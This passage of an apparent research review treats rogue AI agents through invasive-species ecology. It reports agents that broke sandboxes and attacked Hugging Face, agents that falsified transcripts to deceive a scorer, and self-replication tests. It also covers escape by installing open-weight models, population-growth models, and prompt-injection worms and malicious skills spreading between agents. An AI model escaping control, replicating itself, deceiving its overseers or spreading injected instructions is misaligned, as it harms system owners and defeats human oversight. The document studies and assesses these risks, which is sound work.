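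Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discusses the gym booking alongside the far more serious incidents in tests. In each case, an agent met an obstacle to an ordinary goal, found a weakness in somebody else's computer system and used it. The gym case is useful mainly because it happened in everyday use, which weakens the idea that agents do this only when researchers give them hacking exercises with the safeguards off.

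### Weights that people let out

The best-known leak of model weights involved no action by an AI. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It reviewed each researcher's application for the weights and sent them to those it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to a full copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

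Meta asked websites to take down copies of the leaked LLaMA model, with little effect. Within days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download.

Meta used an application form to control who received a copy of the model, but then relied on recipients to follow the licence, which was the only restriction on sharing the file further. A single recipient, or one person with access to a recipient's files, could leak it. The more researchers Meta approved, the more likely a leak became.

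In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model made by the French company Mistral similarly turned up on Hugging Face under another name. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Here too, the developer had given the file to someone it had reason to trust.

Whoever posted LLaMA did so deliberately, but Meta had intended only restricted sharing, so whether the leak counts as intentional depends on whose intention is considered. The biological categories don't clearly settle this because they assume that a single party keeps the organism. The closest comparison is again the garden trade, where a customer might hand out cuttings of a plant that the nursery had agreed to supply only to botanists. No agent is known to have become uncontrolled as a result of the leak, and LLaMA was far too weak to have sustained one.

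The LLaMA leak and the OpenAI incident differed in how the models got out and whether they could be contained. OpenAI's agents needed great skill to get out, went undetected by the company for twelve days, and stopped when it ended their runs. LLaMA's weights got out without any skill on the model's part, were public from the first hour, and are still available. Better sandboxes would not have prevented Meta's leak, and stricter vetting of recipients would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were already running inside the company. If a model could survive on its own, the leak would be the worse event.

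### What case reports can't show

These cases are a poor basis for estimating general rates. AISI's figures imply that agents acted out of bounds in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But all the runs used the same challenge, some had the faulty prompt, and some of the later agents had picked up what an earlier one left for them. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

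The same difficulty affects the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. A few others read the messages, judged the attack unethical and left. Most of the 700 were evidently following a path that others had opened, so 700 is too high a count of separate escapes, but one is too low because two agents independently broke out of the innermost layer of the sandbox on 9 July.

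The number of undetected cases is even harder to estimate. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion into its servers, AISI noticed odd traffic, and Andrew found out because his agent told him. An agent that did less, or acted more quietly, might have gone unnoticed in all three settings. Anthropic has made the most systematic search so far. It scanned its test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is evidence against a large hidden number of serious cases in those tests, provided Claude judges its own behavior fairly. The search covers only one company's records, and nobody could run one like it on the computers of everyone who uses an agent.

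The reports also don't show how the same models behave with their usual safeguards. OpenAI later ran experiments to find out. It found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. It also found that its monitor of agents' written reasoning, which it hadn't been running on the original tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These figures come from OpenAI's own experiments, which it designed with the incident in mind. Even if they hold generally, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a product with many millions of users, some of whom will also set their agents impossible tasks.

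Most of what outsiders know about the largest case comes directly or indirectly from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness, which makes it hard to argue that they didn't know the rules.

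The investigators set out the narrow terms of their own investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the dates, and nearly all the records they studied were from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the origins in May and the later attack on OpenAI's network. They couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. They spent six days on the premises and had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public, although the investigators state that they noted every important removal. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty.

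The evidence also had problems. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified while practising how to deceive the scorer. Those the investigators found were small and obvious, but skilful ones would be hard to find. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators say they can't rule out deliberate deception. The basic counts are probably sound, because they rest on a large store of messages that could be traced to the agents that wrote them, but judgements about why the agents acted are less certain.

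METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. No company has to let investigators in on such terms after an incident like this, so the public record of future escapes will depend partly on how OpenAI's competitors think this investigation turned out for OpenAI.

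## Experiments and models of whether an agent that gets out can persist

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 most likely did all their reasoning on OpenAI's machines, and their attack subsided when many of their runs ended, so the incident is not evidence that an agent could survive without its developer. Sourbut (2026) similarly writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but that a full escape is still hypothetical.

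Biologists distinguish introduction from establishment because many introductions fail. In the Czech Republic, about three-quarters of the plant species that escaped from cultivation never established themselves. An agent could likewise get out and then run out of money, lose its server, or fail to set up another copy before somebody shut it down.

### Four tests of self-replication

RepliBench, the 2025 set of tasks, tests the necessary skills separately, for example by asking a model to pass a financial service's identity check or buy computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

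Three other studies tested whether agents could replicate themselves from start to finish. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University described theirs in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a test in which an automated process keeps trying to shut the agent down. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required the agents to break into the new machine first. Each study gave the agents some help and left out part of the problem.

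| Test | Models | Task | Help | Best result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, as AISI reported it in December 2025 | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | Separate skills | Simplified versions of real tasks | Over 60% | Doing everything in sequence, unnoticed |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | 32 systems, all with open weights | Start a working copy on another machine | Login details for that machine | 7 of 10 attempts; 11 systems succeeded at least once | Breaking in, paying, hiding |
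| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, February 2026 | 21 model variants | Keep a service running while a process removes its copies | Permission to start programs | 70% | Leaving the group of machines |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | 10 models, four with open weights | Break into a machine and install a working model | The machine's name, one easy weakness, no defences | 81% | Finding machines, resisting removal |

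Even models from 2024 could copy themselves if somebody gave them access to another machine. Pan and colleagues told each agent to replicate itself but not how. The agent had to work out which files it consisted of, transfer them, install software that the researchers had deliberately left off its list of requirements, and start both the model and the agent program. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three of ten attempts. However, the original and the copy were on the same physical server, so the agent never had to move its files far. Pan and colleagues used only open-weight models, because a copy that rented its model would still depend on whoever hosted the model.

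An extra copy doesn't help an agent persist if it is as exposed as the original. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test, nobody told the agents to replicate. Their task was to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly shrank the group of copies that provided it. Eighteen of the 21 variants started new copies in at least some runs, but many only enlarged the group that the process was shrinking. Only seven set up a separate group that the process didn't touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70% of its runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced more surplus copies than any other model but set up a separate group in only 20% of its runs.

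These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones would probably plan better. The agents stayed within one cluster, whose administrators could have stopped everything. New copies of agents that ran on closed models such as Claude still used the same hosted model, so this copying doesn't meet the laboratory's own definition of self-replication.

Models were better at breaking in than at the steps that follow. AISI found them weakest at the late stages, such as installing themselves and keeping their access. In later tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target machine in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but only six (16%) ended with a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5, raised that figure to 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Among open-weight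 models, the small Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B reached 19%.

All these percentages leave out refusals, which were common. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and counting those as failures would reduce its rate from 19% to 7%. GPT-5.4's would fall from 33% to 15%. Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, especially since people can remove refusals from models with published weights. But the percentages overstate how often an unmodified model would replicate on request, and they don't show whether any model would try without being asked.

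Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They saved the state of a machine that a Qwen3.5-122B agent had set up and restarted it with a new target. Leaving out refusals, 9% of runs succeeded at this second step and 6% at a third. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It spread to prepared machines in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each new copy attacked the next machine without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment. The chain is good evidence that the copies worked, but an agent on the open internet wouldn't have a series of suitable machines prepared for it.

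More models can now replicate themselves. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security steps. GLM-5.2 is the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack. How well the result applies to the real world depends on how hard the removed steps are.

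### Escaped agents running on published weights

In its 29 successful runs, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, not of itself. Closed models have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them Qwen's published weights to install instead. In some runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face rather than transferring the 119-gigabyte file they had provided, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did so most often.

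An agent can escape from a company without taking its own weights. It can install a published model and give that model the same instructions and tools so it can carry on. This can happen even if the company guards its weights perfectly, and checking that they are still in place will not reveal the escape. One developer's decision to publish weights can therefore help an agent escape from another developer.

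Similarly, an escaped cage bird can eat the berries of a garden shrub and drop the seeds in a wood. The bird got there by escaping, and the shrub got there because a nursery sold it and the bird carried its seeds. With agents, the first one's exit counts as an escape and the agents it sets up elsewhere count as unaided spread. That classification is correct, but it leaves out the publisher, without whom the escaped agent would have had nothing to install.

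The successor is usually weaker than the agent that installed it. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, but the Qwen model it installed succeeded in only 19% at the same task. Unless an agent keeps renting a closed model or manages to take its weights along, survival after the first generation would depend on the ability of the best published model, which is some months behind the best closed one.

The weaker model is also much cheaper to run. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single high-end processor, which rents for one or two dollars an hour, while a frontier model needs a cluster. An escaped agent might therefore do better running a published model it can afford than running its own weights.

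*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that agents that spread by copying a weights file can't evolve, because the copies are exact. The copies also have the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one should stop the rest, at least until some change their instructions or tools.

Hintze tested ways of reproducing that allow variation. In the simplest, a tiny model wrote out a program that trained its successor, and occasional copying errors acted as mutations. About 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal, since nearly any change breaks a program. Selection did improve later versions. Hintze also had a small but real language model train its successor, which took days of computing and passed on only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze considers this infeasible for large models for now.

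A method that needs less computing would be to copy the weights and train the copy a little further. Hintze discusses this without testing it, but Muennighoff and colleagues retrained a Qwen model quickly, which suggests that the further training needn't take much. The selection among stray agents that Grey and Segerie expect is therefore possible in principle, though it would take more hardware than keeping an agent running.

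### When a population of separate agents grows

A successful replication doesn't guarantee a growing population, because agents also disappear. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a standard ecological model that compares gains with losses. They divide time into rounds, each about as long as one attempt to add agents, and use four quantities:

- N is the number of agents in the population.
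- q is the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that each successful agent adds.
- μ (mu) is the share of agents lost per round, because their money runs out, their access expires or somebody shuts them down.

If the agents work separately, the population gains κqN agents per round on average and loses μN. The expected change is therefore N(κq − μ), and the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ.

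In an invented example, 10% of the agents disappear each round (μ = 0.1) and each success adds half an agent on average (κ = 0.5). The population then grows only if each agent's success rate is above 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. If the rate is only 5%, the population shrinks by 7.5% per round, whatever its size, because successes and losses are both proportional to the number of agents. Ten thousand such agents would still take about 120 rounds to fall to one.

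### Cooperation and the Allee effect

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could each use what the others had found. To represent this, Crawley and Tanaka replace q with p(N), the chance that a joint attempt by all N agents succeeds. A success adds κ agents for each member of the group, and the population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

They derive p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, in which every step opens several further options. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by the number of branches, B. They assume that going deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, at a rate ρ (rho). The chance of failure then falls as a power of the work done. If N agents do N times the work of one agent without duplicating each other's efforts, the result is

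p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × N^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B.

Here p(1) is a lone agent's chance of success, and β (beta) measures how much cooperation helps. Suppose, again with invented values, that a lone agent succeeds 5% of the time and β is 0.05, so p(N) = 1 − 0.95 × N^(−0.05). Cooperation is weak in this example, since doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 3.4%. The population stops shrinking when p(N) reaches the required 0.2, which happens when N^0.05 = 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875. This gives N = 1.1875^20, or about 31 agents.

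| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −7.5% |
| 10 | 15% | −2.3% |
| 31 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 25% | +2.3% |
| 1,000 | 33% | +6.4% |
| 10,000 | 40% | +10.0% |

The agents in every row are equally capable, but a group of ten would die out and a group of a hundred would multiply, solely because of their number.

Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. An agent that can copy itself doesn't need a mate, but in this model it may still need other copies of itself to make new copies faster than it loses them.

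A laboratory could test a group of 16 agents in a safety evaluation, find that it can't sustain itself, and then deploy thousands of the same agents, which together might exceed the threshold. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments while measuring how their joint ability grows. At the time of their paper, OpenAI had published results on cybersecurity-related tasks for groups of up to 16 agents, but it had run about 10,000 at once on a math problem.

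### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't say that any present population is near a threshold. The little evidence on β comes from OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, the fitted values range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much the model reasoned. Using these values instead of the 0.05 in the example would put the threshold anywhere from about 12 agents to nearly 1,000. Three group sizes are too few to show that the formula holds for larger groups, and the test didn't involve adding agents.

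Cooperation may also work less well than the formula assumes. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the threshold rises from 463 agents to 1,714 if the agents partly duplicate each other's work. If a shared coordinator or message board becomes a bottleneck, weak cooperation may not produce growth at any size. If crowding makes large groups less effective, the example population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents.

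The example also assumes that the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, but a larger population should be easier to notice. Suppose the share lost starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point for every hundred agents. The threshold would rise only from 31 to about 34, but growth would stop at around 1,400 agents. Like most alien species, the population would be established without taking over everything.

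The model assumes that losses are gradual and steady, but they may also come all at once. OpenAI, for example, could stop all its agents by ending their runs. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, far more than the 31 in the example, but the larger number matters little while a single company can stop them all. It would matter more if the agents had first moved to machines with many different owners.

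Faster shutdowns have a large effect in the model. If defenders doubled the share lost per round from 10% to 20%, the required success rate would rise to 40% and the threshold from 31 agents to about 9,800. Actual defenders may be much slower. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion, while replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests. If half of all stray agents survived for 10 days and each attempt took an hour, only about 0.3% would disappear per round. An agent that added one other per success would then need to succeed only once in roughly 350 attempts, which it could do without any cooperation. However, an agent that occupied an expensive processor day and night might attract attention sooner than an ordinary intruder.

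The equations also describe averages, so they understate the risk to a typical group. In the example, a group of 31 has a one-in-five chance per round of growing by 40% (a gain of 50% less the usual loss of 10%) and a four-in-five chance of shrinking by 10%. The average change is zero, but one success and four failures turn 100 agents into 92. A typical group would need about 80 agents, not 31, before it tended to grow, though some smaller groups would survive because of an early success and some larger ones would still die out.

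### Limits on machines and money

The least realistic assumption is that the agents never run short of resources. Crawley and Tanaka keep κ constant, which implies that the thousandth agent finds a machine as easily as the first. A thousand agents running on Qwen3.6-27B would need a thousand high-end processors, which together would cost $1,000 to $2,000 an hour to rent. If the agents couldn't earn that, they would have to use other people's machines without permission. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think finding ones that are also reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

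Opinions differ on whether owners would notice. Hintze expects the secret spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because such a model needs so much computing power. Air and colleagues reply, in effect, that large model files and model servers are routine at organisations that work with AI. Those organisations are also the most likely to have the processors. Criminals already mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, which Crawley and Tanaka regard as a precedent. Hintze's point is more convincing for a model that needs a whole cluster than for one that fits on a single processor.

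Smaller models would relax the limit further. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's experiments suggested small models may be months away from being able to replicate on internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Many such devices have no administrator watching them. An agent small enough to fit on one would be much less capable than those in the tests by Air and colleagues, but it could run on far more devices.

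### Why one large escape can matter more than many small ones

Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system towards N only if it is running and can help add more systems to the population. By that definition, a published model that its users keep under control adds nothing to N, however many people download it.

Stray agents from different users don't automatically form one population. If a thousand downloaders each lose control of one agent and the agents never find each other, then in the worked example they are a thousand populations of one, each likely to die out. A hundred cooperating agents that escaped together would probably grow in number. For cooperating agents, the most important part of propagule pressure is therefore the number of agents in each introduction, not the number of introductions.

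The escapes most likely to exceed a threshold therefore come from organisations that run many cooperating agents, which now include the leading AI companies. A deliberate launch could also exceed the example's threshold, because a person could afford to run a hundred agents on Qwen3.6-27B for a few days, at a total of $100 to $200 an hour. Someone who runs one agent at home and forgets about it is unlikely to start a population.

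This ranking holds only while lone agents are too weak to persist. Once a single agent's chance of success exceeds μ/κ, the threshold disappears and any escaped agent could start a population. The many users of a published model would then matter as much as the few companies with large groups of agents, because only one user would have to make a mistake. Better published models could cause this change, but so could slower defenders or cheaper hardware, even if no model improved.

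Users' agents can also join a population without leaving their owners' machines. In Crawley and Tanaka's account, N can grow by recruiting running systems as well as by creating new ones. If an escaped agent persuaded an AI office assistant to help it, the assistant would count towards N, even though its owner had lost nothing and might still believe the assistant was under control.

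## Spread between agents through shared software, files and messages

Agents can also spread through text alone, whether it is the files that make up an agent, an add-on someone installs for it, or a message it reads. Nobody has released or lost a model in these cases, so the closest biological categories are contaminants, stowaways and corridors.

### Agents made of text files

OpenClaw, the program that ran the Australian gym-booking agent, quickly became popular in early 2026. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each agent has a folder of plain text files, with one for its personality, another for its working rules and others for its memories. The owner can add skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with program code, for particular tasks. OpenClaw passes the files to a language model at the start of every session without checking who wrote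 them. Anyone can download OpenClaw, but the model usually runs on a hosting company's servers. More than 40,000 copies of OpenClaw were active in April 2026.

An agent can copy its files to another server and start a second agent there. Text from someone else can also get into a running agent's files, which changes that agent without adding a new one.

### Personality self-replicators

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, argued that agents would copy their files to new servers well before models could steal their own weights. The files that make an OpenClaw agent unique take up about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. A slow home connection can upload a megabyte of text in about a second but would need more than nine days to upload a terabyte. AI companies also guard model weights, while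 an agent normally has free access to its own files.

In the post's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so with her account while she sleeps. This becomes a problem if she stops paying attention or the copies end up on machines that nobody supervises.

These agents are easy to copy, but each copy depends on the companies that host its model and its server, and has to pay them. For this reason the post compares the agents to computer viruses and predicts that they will do less harm than models that take their weights with them. It also predicts that the agents, unlike exact copies of weights, will evolve, because an agent changes its own files whenever it saves a memory, and its copies inherit the change.

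One reader, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, objected that such agents were effective only with an expensive frontier model, and that the agent rarely acted without asking permission. Another doubted that agents could get past websites' checks for bots, and expected many visible failures before any success. A third pointed out that cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail. The post's author accepted that the few companies with good enough models could intervene effectively at first, but thought it would be hard to find the agents among the tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments) these companies already process each day. The author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that people start.

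Another reader argued that the agents could succeed even if they were bad at looking after money. An agent that can afford 500 million tokens could give them all to one copy or give 100 copies 5 million each. If a scammer empties one copy's wallet, the other 99 carry on. This is propagule pressure again, except that the agent would decide how many copies to introduce.

The objections about cost and passivity have weakened since March. The reader who raised them expected them to hold for six to nine months, until open-weight models matched the best closed models of that time. Open models have probably reached that level, since they now trail closed models by only a few months on general measures. The passivity objection is also weaker because the gym-booking agent removed a stranger's reservation without asking first. The objection about money has held up better, since there are still few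 well-documented cases of agents that earn enough to cover their own expenses.

### Carrying a persona to another model

An agent whose host refuses to serve it could move its files to another model, but it might not behave the same way there. In 2025 some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o became attached to personas that claimed to have "awakened", and shared the prompts that produced them. The same prompts generally reproduced the personas poorly on other models. Because OpenAI controlled the weights, it was able to suppress the personas by training models against them, rerouting suspicious conversations and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat service.

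In an experiment published in April 2026, researchers gave one such persona more help. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to support it. The persona and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then discussed what a successor should preserve and generated 50 training conversations. The researchers used these to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o and a copy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

To see what the training had changed, they asked each model, without the persona's prompt, to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2. They subtracted the average rating of the other six from the awakened persona's rating. This difference rose from −1.08 for ordinary GPT-4o to +1.38 for the successor, but only from +0.25 to +0.42 for Llama.

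The original persona also tried to pick out its own answer from 50 pairs, each containing one of its answers and one from a successor. It was right 58% of the time against the GPT-4o successor and 52% against the Llama successor, which is close to guessing. But both successors had the persona's prompt for this test. When the GPT-4o successor didn't have the prompt, the original told the two apart in 49 of 50 pairs. The original also mistook ordinary GPT-4o with the prompt for itself in 39 of 50 pairs, so the prompt evidently accounts for much of the likeness.

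In the experiment, a persona helped to plan its own transfer, but people provided the training access and the helper, so the result doesn't show that a persona could carry out the transfer itself. A stray agent might not need a close likeness to spread, as long as it keeps copying itself once it is running on the new model.

### Instructions that spread by message

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In 2024 researchers built Morris II, named after a 1988 worm, to show that plain text could spread the same way between AI assistants. They sent the text in an email. When an assistant later drew on that email to write a new one, it leaked data and copied the text into the new email, which exposed the next assistant. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test ran in a controlled setting, not on public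 email, and used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes two other early demonstrations. In Agent Smith, a single manipulated image spread through chats between pairs of agents until it affected almost all of a simulated population of up to a million. In Prompt Infection, agents within one system passed harmful text to each other.

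Zhang and colleagues tested unmodified OpenClaw software instead of a simplified assistant. A trial succeeded if their AgentWorm text got into an agent's permanent files, caused a harmful action after a restart, and then contacted other agents. They ran 2,250 trials with five models, and 63% succeeded at all three steps. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. They also measured how many agents the text could reach in a row, up to five.

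| Route | Success rate, all models | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 agents |
| Recommended skill | 82% | 4.8 agents |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 agents |

Chains of direct messages were shortest because each agent reworded the text slightly, which made the instructions vaguer. Skills and web pages were passed on unchanged. Their chains often reached the limit of five, so the test doesn't show how far they could have gone.

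All the agents ran on one physical computer, in a private network, and talked through a simulated message channel. Real channels carry other traffic and have people who might notice an odd request. The test also allowed the text up to three attempts per agent, each with up to eight turns of conversation. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower and less successful. However, the test used real software with its default settings.

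OpenClaw already included an effective defence in sandboxing, which discarded changes to an agent's files at the end of the session. With it switched on, the worm failed in every trial. But none of the 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub had it switched on. Only a minority of those files came from active deployments, so the true share of users with sandboxing is uncertain. Blocking risky commands stopped the harmful action but barely reduced the spread. Infected agents could still pass on the worm without doing visible harm, which would make the infection harder for an owner to notice.

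### Whether messages resemble ballast water

Messages between agents would resemble ballast water, which carries stowaways, if the amount of traffic mattered more than what a particular message says.

Zhang and colleagues' projections support the part about traffic. Like the population model for cooperating agents, they weigh gains against losses. If each infected agent contacts k others per round and a fraction s of the contacts succeed, it infects ks others at first. With five contacts, that is 4.2 for MiniMax and 2.0 for Kimi. If owners clean a fraction γ (gamma) of the infected agents each round, the infected share settles at

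1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + ks).

For Kimi, if owners clean 5% of infected agents per round, this gives an infected share of 1 − 0.051/1.10, or about 95% of all agents. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents each round, 37% of all agents would stay infected. But if each agent met only one other per round, with the average success rate of 63%, cleaning half would make the infection die out. The 95% isn't a forecast, because the five contacts are an assumption and nobody has measured how long a round would last. But the model shows why the number of contacts could decide whether an infection persists.

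Across all models, the three harmful actions in the test succeeded in 57% to 69% of trials, a narrower range than for the routes. But when the GLM-5 model received the text by direct message, one action succeeded in 62% of trials and another in only 16%, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that success doesn't depend on the harmful action at all.

A detector developed alongside Morris II works more like ballast treatment, flagging outgoing messages that resemble incoming ones regardless of their content. In its test, it caught every self-copying message and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. A worm whose text changes as agents reword it might be harder to catch this way.

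### Harmful add-ons in skill registries

Agents get skills mainly from public registries, where anyone can publish a skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in the 91 days to 22 June 2026. By then, 78% of the skills had no user stars or comments. Most contained text suggesting access to powerful functions, such as running commands or using a network.

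Attackers were already publishing malicious skills. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an early audit of 2,857 skills that found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign called ClawHavoc. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), the networking company Cisco put the campaign at over 800 skills in March, roughly 20% of the registry. That would mean the registry held about 4,000 skills, but Xiong and Zhang count 33,399 for 20 March, of which 800 would be only 2.4%. *SKILLLITE* also describes a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed only 157 as malicious.

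Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, later re-examined the 157 skills and judged only 95 to be clearly malicious, about one in a thousand of the skills in the original study. Some of the others were risky or suspicious, but without clear evidence of bad intent. The team also rechecked 703 skills collected as harmful in *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Removing duplicates left 193, of which the team confirmed 148 as harmful.

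Even so, the attacks have continued. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases across seven registries, including 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already had security checks. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered a report by the security company Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, covers another field report, from November. Later that month, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* described a fake copy that had passed three security scans and was still available.

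Scanning is difficult because harmless skills often do the same things as harmful ones, such as using passwords or running commands. ClawHub's three scanners gave different results for 38% of the skills that all three checked. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best detector missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. If a registry had 65,000 skills and 65 were malicious, a detector with those error rates would catch about 60 of the malicious ones but also flag about 4,100 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 70 would be correct.

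A malicious skill fits the contaminant category if knowing the type of goods helps to predict the pest, as it does with beetles in maples. The type of skill does help somewhat, since about a third of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected targeted cryptocurrency, and attackers also tend to copy popular skills. But the publisher was a better predictor, because just two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so an inspector would do better to check the publisher than the type of skill. The skills in Zenity's report fit the category less well because they turned harmful after people had come to trust them, whereas the beetles are already in the maples when they clear customs.

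Guo and colleagues found mostly ordinary malware, such as password stealers, in the skills they collected. Only 12 of the 703 skills targeted the agent's own goals or instructions. One skill's text rewrote the agent's purpose and included an instruction to spread the new purpose to other agents, but Guo and colleagues don't report that the agent did so. Most of these attacks don't copy themselves, so they depend on new downloads, much as some rainbow trout populations depend on restocking. A registry can stop new downloads by removing the skill, but copies remain on users' machines.

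### Links between agent platforms

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the best-known candidate for a corridor, since it let agents with different owners read each other's posts. Interest in it was high in early 2026 and then nearly disappeared. It was never clear how many of the posts agents wrote without being told what to say, so Moltbook is poor evidence of how agents behave when connected.

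Different companies' agents can use the same skills, so a harmful skill written for one may work on another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Hermes, an independently developed agent program that can install skills from ClawHub. Its scanner blocked the original harmful versions every time, but adapted versions got past it and succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also studies spread between different agent programs, through files that agents save and read again later. Closing the message channel between two agents wouldn't stop this kind of spread if both could still open the same files.

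Agents can also affect each other without exchanging instructions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* examines financial agents, which can do this through market prices. If one agent sells and the price falls, others may sell too. Isolating compromised agents doesn't help here because none is compromised. This may be a serious risk, but it is less like an invasion than the other cases, since only the behaviour spreads and every agent stays under its owner's control.

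### Ordinary computer worms as a comparison

A computer worm is a better comparison than an alien species for text that passes between running agents. Unlike an introduced mink, a worm takes over machines that are already there, can cross the world in minutes, and often relies on a weakness that many machines share. Its victims also still own their machines and can clean them.

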